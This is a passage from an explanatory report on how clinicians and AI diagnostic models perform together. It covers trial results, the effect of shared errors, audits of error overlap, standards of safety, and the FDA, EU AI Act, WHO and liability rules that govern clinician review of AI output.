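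AI has also helped doctors find polyps during colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it, and another of 1,058 patients in which the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the extra adenomas in the smaller trial were under 10 millimetres across. Neither trial measured whether patients later developed fewer bowel cancers.

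### Diagnosing written cases

Pairs have done less well in trials where physicians diagnose patients from written descriptions. In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only the usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One explanation was that the physicians had little practice at prompting a language model, as about a third had never used one.

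In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better workflow would help. They gave 70 American physicians the same cases and used the same 19-point scoring scheme. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, and point out where they agreed and disagreed. One group saw GPT-4's analysis before answering, while the other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise.

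Physicians working with the AI clearly outperformed those using only conventional resources, averaging 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75%. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. The differences between the two workflows, and between the pairs and GPT-4 alone, were not statistically significant, so the trial found no evidence that the pairs outperformed the model.

The improvement over physicians alone may be slightly overstated. The 75% comes from the answers physicians gave before they saw the AI's analysis, so their revised answers also benefited from a second look at the case. A group that revised its answers without AI would have shown how much the second look helped.

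AI advice also made some answers worse. When physicians revised their answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Most of the drops were one point out of four. The AI mainly prevented very low scores, so a hospital might gain more than these averages suggest by using it on the cases its physicians find hardest.

In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, AI raised pathologists' accuracy, but the results show the same pattern once the model's own accuracy is included. The model was wrong on 15 of 658 cases, so on its own it would have been 97.7% accurate.

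| Trial | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Written cases, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Written cases, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Lung pathology slides | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% |

Reviews of trials with language models have reached similar conclusions. Bokov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one, although the size of the benefit varied and many studies had a high risk of bias. One also found that a clinician and a model together did not reliably outperform the better of the two alone. Bokov and colleagues also describe a trial of treatment decisions in which GPT-4 improved physicians' scores but made them slower. Physicians using GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

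### Newer models against physicians

Models have become much stronger since GPT-4. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a test of an OpenAI reasoning model in *Science*. They used the records of real emergency patients and judged the model's diagnoses at three points between arrival and hospital admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%.

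Microsoft published a larger comparison in *Science* in October. Its system, MAI-DxO, does not receive the whole case at once. It asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive, which is closer to what a doctor does than answering a finished case description. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results:

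| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complex published cases, with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Complex published cases, without references | – | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The 304 complex cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are unusual. A hospital doctor would probably call in specialists for such a patient, but Microsoft compared the system only with individual physicians. The emergency cases are a fairer guide to ordinary work, and the gap there was still 33 percentage points. Both sets of cases were simulated, so the results do not show whether patients would do better.

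These comparisons also do not measure how well a physician would do with help from MAI-DxO, though one who accepted all its diagnoses would score 83% on the complex cases.

### How shared errors limit the pair

A clinician can rescue the model only on cases that the model gets wrong and the clinician would get right. The number of such cases depends on error overlap. If the clinician errs at rate *p* and the model at rate *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*, then the share of cases that both get wrong is

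*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose the clinician misses the diagnosis in 20% of cases and the model in 10%. If their errors are independent, *r* is zero and both miss the same 2% of cases. If *r* is 0.5, both miss the same 8%. The results for 1,000 patients are as follows.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the clinician misses | 180 | 120 |
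| Only the model misses | 80 | 20 |
| Both miss | 20 | 80 |

If the clinician and model always settled disagreements correctly, together they would miss 20 patients if their errors were independent and 80 if their errors were correlated. The model alone would miss 100 in either case. The clinician therefore adds little when the errors overlap heavily, even though neither the clinician's accuracy nor the model's has changed.

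Real pairs do not settle every disagreement correctly. If their errors are independent, the clinician and the model disagree on 260 patients and the model is right in 180 of those cases, so the pair must settle at least 69% of disagreements correctly to match the model alone. If their errors are correlated, they disagree on 140 patients and the model is right in 120 of those cases, so the pair must settle at least 86% correctly. Settling disagreements by coin toss would leave 150 patients with a missed diagnosis in both situations, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the model alone.

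Clinicians and models can make the same errors without influencing each other, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 80% of cases are easy, and the clinician misses 10% of them and the model 2%. The other 20% are hard, and the clinician misses 60% of them and the model 42%. Overall, the clinician still misses 20% of cases and the model 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they miss the same case about 5% of the time, more than twice the 2% expected if their errors were independent across all cases.

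*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which different programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. Each version went through a million tests, and the versions failed together far more often than if their errors had been independent. The paper also cites research in which breast lesions that were hard for radiologists were hard for AI too.

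The lung pathology trial allows a rough estimate of how much the pathologists' errors overlapped with the model's. Working alone, the pathologists were wrong in 16.8% of readings. If their errors had been unrelated to the model's, they would have been wrong in about 20 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong. They were wrong in at least 81. Those 120 readings came from only 15 slides, so the true overlap could be quite different, but the errors are unlikely to have been independent.

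Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. The models' errors differed more from the physicians' errors than from one another's. A physician may therefore be a better check on a language model than a second language model, provided the physician is accurate enough and works independently.

A model's opinion can easily lose its independence if the model sees the physician's diagnosis first. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 listed all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first, even though GPT-4 had been instructed to ignore the physician's answer. A hospital could prevent this by running the model on the patient's record before giving it the physician's diagnosis.

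### Auditing the overlap

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure error overlap on their own patients before adopting a language model. A clinician first records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's output. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and experts judge both answers against an agreed standard. Each case falls into one of the four groups in the table above. The hospital later repeats the exercise with clinicians using the model, because they may not follow its advice when it is right.

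In their example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The clinician's error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, roughly half the 15 observed.

Amoei and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence. The model in the example would fail this rule, even though it was right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician got wrong and the correlation between their errors was only about 0.10. A hospital that applied the rule strictly could give up a useful second opinion because of a modest overlap in errors. The number and seriousness of shared errors would be a better guide than the ratio alone. Amoei and colleagues do recommend a separate, stricter limit for errors that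 could cause serious harm.

The audit would also need far more cases than most hospitals could review. If the errors were independent, a model with these error rates would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Most failures would occur because the sample was too small to give a clear result, and the hospital would then have to review more cases or restrict the model's use. Several hospitals could pool their results, but the pooled figure might not apply to each hospital's clinicians and patients.

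Even a small audit could help a hospital choose between models. Two models may each be right 90% of the time, while one tends to fail on the same cases as the clinicians and the other catches most of the clinicians' errors. The more accurate model therefore doesn't always work better with a clinician. Suppose a hospital's model misses 10% of cases, including 2% that the clinician also misses, and an update misses only 8%, including 7% that the clinician also misses. The update is more accurate alone, but it raises the lowest error rate the pair could reach from 2% to 7%. Amoei and colleagues call such a change "complementarity drift" and want a new audit after every important update.

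Amoei and colleagues recommend asking a second clinician, who has not seen either answer, when the clinician and the model disagree. In their example, that would mean 140 extra opinions for every 1,000 patients, plus one for each case where both were wrong in different ways. This is feasible for a screening programme that already holds consensus meetings, but difficult in a clinic with one doctor. The audit is still a proposal, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such results for a language model.

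### Which tasks favour the pair

Sánchez concludes that AI helps clinicians with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. For diagnosis, the review relies on the 2024 trial with GPT-4 and leaves out the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI did help. The type of task also doesn't explain the lung pathology result, since reading slides is a detection task and the model alone still did better than the clinician and model together.

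The difference in accuracy between clinician and model explains more. If they are equally accurate, each is right in half of the disagreements where one of them is right, however much their errors overlap. The pair then outperforms both members if it settles more than half of those disagreements correctly. Mammography is close to this situation, because the AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. On Microsoft's complex cases, by contrast, the physicians were right 36% of the time and the system 83%. If their errors were independent, a physician working with the system would have to settle about 90% of such disagreements correctly just to match the system alone.

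A clinician and a model together also do better when the clinician can check the model's suggestion quickly. During a colonoscopy, the software marks a spot and the doctor can look at it more closely within seconds, so a wrong mark does the patient little harm. But when a model suggests that a patient may have a rare autoimmune disease, the physician usually cannot confirm it without a blood test or a specialist.

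The model alone does better when it is much more accurate than the available clinicians, the input contains nearly everything that matters, and the clinician cannot reliably tell which outputs are wrong. Reading retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease comes close to meeting these conditions where no specialist is available. Simulated diagnosis seems to meet them too, but partly because of how researchers prepare the cases. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians received the patient's history, examination findings and test results in writing, so somebody had already decided which questions to ask and noticed which answers mattered.

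In ordinary care, the record may lack the most important fact. *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?* (Štajduhar, 2026) gives the examples of a symptom nobody mentioned and a patient who has stopped taking a medicine without anyone recording it. If a patient's blood pressure is high and the record lists two drugs for it, a model that reads only the record may recommend a third. A doctor who asks about the drugs may learn that the patient stopped taking them a month ago because they caused dizziness. The doctor's advantage here comes from asking, so it would shrink if the model could also question the patient.

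A clinician may do better alone than with a systematically biased model, as in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. A hospital can prevent this only if it finds the bias first.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess that would bring the comparison closer to ordinary care. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the same patients independently. If the researchers also report which cases the physicians and the model each got wrong, the study could show how often a physician and a strong model are both wrong about the same real patient.

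## What counts as safe enough, and who answers for errors

To decide whether to use a model, a hospital needs a judgment about how many errors are acceptable and which patients may bear them, even if it has complete data on how well clinicians and the model perform together. Regulators rarely specify an acceptable number of errors. They focus on what the reviewing clinician should be able to do, and a clinician who misses an error gets much of the blame.

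### Four standards

People who call a model safe enough may mean that it does no worse than usual care, that it outperforms the best clinician, that it keeps serious harm below a fixed rate, or that it does more good than harm in every group of patients. A model can meet one of these standards but fail another.

Suppose a hospital tests two models on the same 10,000 patients, with a clinician reviewing every output. The table gives the number of serious errors that remain.

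| | Usual care | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No earlier surgery (9,000 patients) | 108 | 63 | 99 |
| Earlier surgery (1,000 patients) | 12 | 27 | 11 |
| All | 120 | 90 | 110 |

The hospital's best clinician would make 80 serious errors on these patients, and the hospital has set a limit of 1%, or 100 errors.

| Standard | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than usual care | Pass | Pass |
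| Better than the best clinician | Fail | Fail |
| Serious errors below 1% | Pass | Fail |
| Every group better off than with usual care | Fail | Pass |

Model A makes fewer errors overall but more than doubles them among patients who have had surgery. If the hospital used Model A only for the other 9,000 patients and kept usual care for the surgery group, total errors would fall to 75. That would meet all four standards, if the last one requires only that no group be worse off.

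Comparing a tool with usual care makes most sense where patients have no better alternative, but it can set a low standard. At the Kenyan clinics that tested AI Consult, reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool, so a tool that reduced this to 34% would meet that standard.

Few patients see the best clinicians, so requiring a model to outperform them may keep it from ever reaching patients it could help. Still, one reason to expect more of a model than of an average doctor is that a fault in a widely sold model affects patients at every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients.

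A fixed limit on serious harm doesn't compare a model with usual care, so it can reject a model that would make patients safer. If usual care seriously harms 4% of patients, a 1% limit would reject a model that cut the figure to 2%. The hospital also has to specify what it is counting, such as errors per score or patients affected per day. The Epic sepsis model scores each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. If one score in 10,000 were dangerously wrong, and the errors were independent, about 1% of patients would receive a dangerously wrong score each day.

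The group standard stops better results for most patients from hiding worse results for a few, but it is hard to test. Model B's 11 errors among 1,000 surgery patients are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.5% to 2%, so the model may be worse for these patients than usual care.

### Choosing a non-inferiority margin

No trial can prove that a model is exactly as good as usual care, so a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse by more than a margin that researchers choose in advance.

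The FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes how to set the margin, which is how much worse a new treatment can be than the existing one and still be accepted. Researchers first use earlier trials to estimate how much the existing treatment helps compared with no treatment. The margin should be no larger than that benefit, or a useless treatment could pass. Researchers then decide how much of the benefit patients could reasonably give up in return for the new treatment's other advantages.

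Suppose that reading a type of scan in the usual way prevents at least 30 deaths per 10,000 patients. If patients and clinicians insist on keeping two-thirds of this benefit, the margin is 10 deaths per 10,000. The model passes only if the confidence interval excludes 10 or more extra deaths per 10,000. The figure of 30 can come from past trials, but the two-thirds is a judgement about how much the model's advantages matter.

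The Swedish mammography trial's 20% margin allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI support. The trial's confidence interval excluded only increases of more than about 32 per 100,000. Whether this risk is acceptable depends partly on how radiologists use the time saved by doing 44% fewer readings. A programme short of radiologists might use it to see women sooner, while one with enough staff would have less reason to accept the risk.

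A stricter margin requires more participants. With a margin of 10% instead of 20%, the Swedish study would have needed nearly four times as many women for the same chance of success.

Margins can also compound when a company keeps updating a model. If each of four updates causes 20% more errors than the version before it, every one could pass a trial with a 20% margin, yet the last would cause about twice as many errors as the original (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). Comparing every version with the original standard of care prevents this.

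Non-inferiority is also easy to show for a tool that clinicians rarely use. In the British stethoscope trial, doctors used the device so rarely that care in the two groups must have been much the same. The stethoscope would probably have passed a trial that tested only whether it made care worse, but that result would not have shown that it was safe in regular use.

### Ruling out rare harms

Most studies of clinical AI are too small to rule out rare harms. If a model seriously harms a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases is

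(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* cases falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So when no serious harm occurs in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one harm more than 95% of the time.

If 1,000 cases pass without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 per 1,000. Excluding a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harm-free cases. In Utah's first pilot, physicians check 250 renewals in each drug class. Even if none caused harm, that would exclude only rates above 1.2%. A group that makes up 5% of patients would contribute 1,500 of the 30,000 cases, enough to exclude only rates above 1 in 500 for that group.

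Even a model that meets the limit will often fail such a test. If its true rate of harm is 1 in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without causing any. After one harm, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so researchers would need about 47,000 cases, with no further harm, to exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000.

Comparing the rate of rare harms under a model with the rate under usual care takes even more patients. If usual care seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, a randomised trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model doubles that rate.

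These calculations assume that somebody notices every harm, that future patients resemble past ones and that the model stays the same. After an update, earlier cases count only if the developer can show that they still apply.

Hospitals can get a rough answer sooner by estimating each step toward harm separately. Suppose a model produces 30 dangerous outputs on 30,000 stored cases, or 1 in 1,000. If every dangerous output that goes uncorrected seriously harms a patient, clinicians would have to catch 90% of them to reduce serious harm to 1 in 10,000 cases. None of the clinician groups whose detection rates were given earlier caught that many. The required rate may be lower in practice because not every uncorrected output leads to harm, but a hospital that relies on review to meet a limit like this should measure its own clinicians' detection rate.

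### The American test of independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review software can exempt it from regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The FDA (2026) issued the current text on 29 January, replacing a version from 6 January. The guidance itself is not binding, but the Act sets four conditions that software must meet to be exempt:

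- It does not process medical images, or signals or patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these conditions can still be a regulated device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Retinal and X-ray classifiers fail the condition on images, however carefully clinicians check the results. A risk score or language model that works from the patient's record might meet all four conditions. Its developer would then need no FDA authorisation, and the law would let clinician review replace an FDA review of the validation results before hospitals used it.

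An opaque model can in principle meet the condition on independent review. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected patient data. The agency adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, which is difficult with an opaque model. A doctor may know that a model performed well in 50,000 adults but not why it recommends a particular drug for their patient.

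The FDA assumes that reviewers can judge a recommendation if they have enough information and time. Software for urgent decisions does not meet that condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review and automation bias grows under pressure. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and similar information. It would enforce them if the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate antibiotics would presumably not meet the condition either. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

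More time does not guarantee a good review. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and could consult the usual references, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. The FDA says developers may need to run usability tests, but it sets no minimum error-detection rate for reviewers.

The agency also plans not to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This way, developers don't have to pad a list with poor choices. But reviewers often need to question whether only one option is appropriate, and a single recommendation gives them nothing to compare it with.

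### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers, usually the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

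These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if device law requires an outside body to assess the device.

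Article 14 may never apply to some older products. The Act will cover a system put on the market before the 2028 date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private clinic could therefore keep using an opaque classifier put on the market in 2027 under existing device law alone. The rule also gives the manufacturer a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the classifier's errors easier to spot.

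The arrangement may change again before 2028. The Commission can now limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal protection. In December 2025 it also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the wider reform of device law on 3 December 2026. For now, the AI Act's requirements remain directly applicable to medical devices once they take effect, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a statement from Team-NB, the association of bodies that assess devices.

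Article 14 sets a higher standard for reviewers than the American test does. Besides weighing the basis for a recommendation, a clinician has to know the system's limits and resist automation bias. The Act makes companies and hospitals responsible for enabling clinicians to do this, but in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors misled even the trained physicians.

Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three levels of success: a person might take over when the system fails, detect wrong outputs, or work with the system to do better than either alone. Article 14 gives reviewers the power to take over and relies on their ability to detect errors, but it does not require evidence that the clinician and the system together outperform the system alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight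 can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

### The World Health Organization's guidance

The World Health Organization cannot license products, so its guidance only advises governments, developers and health services. In *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), it says that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions, and that AI should be intelligible to the people who use or regulate it. The second recommendation is closer to the views of critics of opaque models than the FDA's test is.

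The WHO recommends checks beyond the clinician at the bedside. Its 2021 guidance recommends "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help to evaluate a system during development and after release. Its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which can handle text, images and other data, warns that health workers may overlook errors they would otherwise have spotted. It recommends that governments require independent audits after the large-scale release of such models, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. These audits could detect harm to one group, such as the harm Model A caused in the example.

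Many tools fall outside the strictest rules. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often develop their own emergency risk scores without regulation, and that the language models used in primary care are often unregulated general-purpose products. A clinician may therefore review output from a model that no regulator has examined.

### The medical boards' position

American medical boards license doctors and can discipline them. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The policy, as quoted by Ashoo, places final responsibility for using AI on the doctor, who "should be held accountable for any harms that occur." It is not binding, but JD Supra points out that the FSMB represents the agencies with authority over how physicians use AI.

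The federation accepts that doctors may be unable to explain exactly how a complex system reached its recommendation, but it still expects them to interpret the output and justify their decisions. That expectation is reasonable if a doctor ignored a clear warning or used a model on the wrong kind of patient, but harder to defend when the doctor had no practical way to spot the error. In the study Ashoo describes, junior clinicians missed about 84% of the false statements, and blaming reviewers for every missed error would have meant blaming them for all of these.

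A clear rule lets patients know whom to hold responsible and gives doctors a reason to check outputs and refuse tools they do not trust. But accountability improves safety only if doctors can act on it. A hospital doctor who cannot see the validation results, switch off the model or take longer over each patient has few ways to reduce the risk.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In American malpractice cases, the central question is usually whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have. Juries often decide this, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

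Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a doctor's choice of treatment harmed a patient. In each scenario, an AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and provided standard care received no similar benefit.

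A radiologist may be in a worse position. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) described to participants a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient suing the radiologist.

| Missed finding | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---:|---:|
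| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns, but participants were more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had been right.

Courts see a one-sided sample of the cases in which clinicians override an AI. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 1,000 of an AI's flags and is right about 990 of them. Those 990 patients avoid needless tests and have no reason to sue, but any of the other ten might. A jury that hears one of those ten cases learns that the AI was right, but may not learn how often it had been wrong. In the radiology experiment, participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rates, so courts could reduce the problem by admitting evidence of those rates.

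Both experiments used short written scenarios, and the participants did not hear witnesses or deliberate as a jury. The results suggest how a lawsuit might go, but not how often patients sue or win. Doctors may still respond to the perceived risk. If agreeing with the AI feels legally safer, they will correct fewer of its false alarms, and a review that the law treats as independent will become less independent.

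### Whether mandatory review protects developers

Mandatory review can shift responsibility from developers to doctors, as the BMJ critique argues, because a developer can say that the clinician should have caught the error. In the United States, designing software for independent review may also keep it outside device regulation, which would let the developer avoid the FDA's evidence requirements as well as some of the blame for errors.

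Developers then have less reason to fix faults they are best placed to find. Suppose a fault injures 100 patients a year across 200 hospitals. Each hospital would see one injury every two years on average and might put it down to bad luck. A developer that collected reports from all the hospitals could recognise the pattern and correct the fault everywhere with one update. Making developers pay for such injuries would give them a stronger reason to collect those reports.

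Moving all liability to developers would cause other problems. A developer cannot stop a hospital from using a model on unsuitable patients or ignoring a safety update. The cost of insurance might also keep useful tools off the market, especially those from small companies. Dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm avoids some of these problems, but patients may then have to sue several parties and prove what went wrong inside an opaque model.

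European law is about to make it easier for patients to prove that an AI product was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely. A clinician's failure to catch a model's error does not in itself free the manufacturer from liability to the patient. The WHO's 2021 guidance suggests that governments also consider no-fault compensation funds, which pay injured patients without requiring them to prove who was to blame. Such funds would help patients sooner but give developers little reason to prevent errors, unless developers' contributions rose with the harm their products caused.

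Autonomous use makes it easier to say who should pay for errors, since no clinician has approved the output. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind LumineticsCore, has argued that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for harm when others use the product as intended. A developer that must pay when its model misses disease has a direct financial reason to measure how often that happens. Makers of models whose output clinicians review could accept the same liability for errors that a clinician had no realistic chance of catching.
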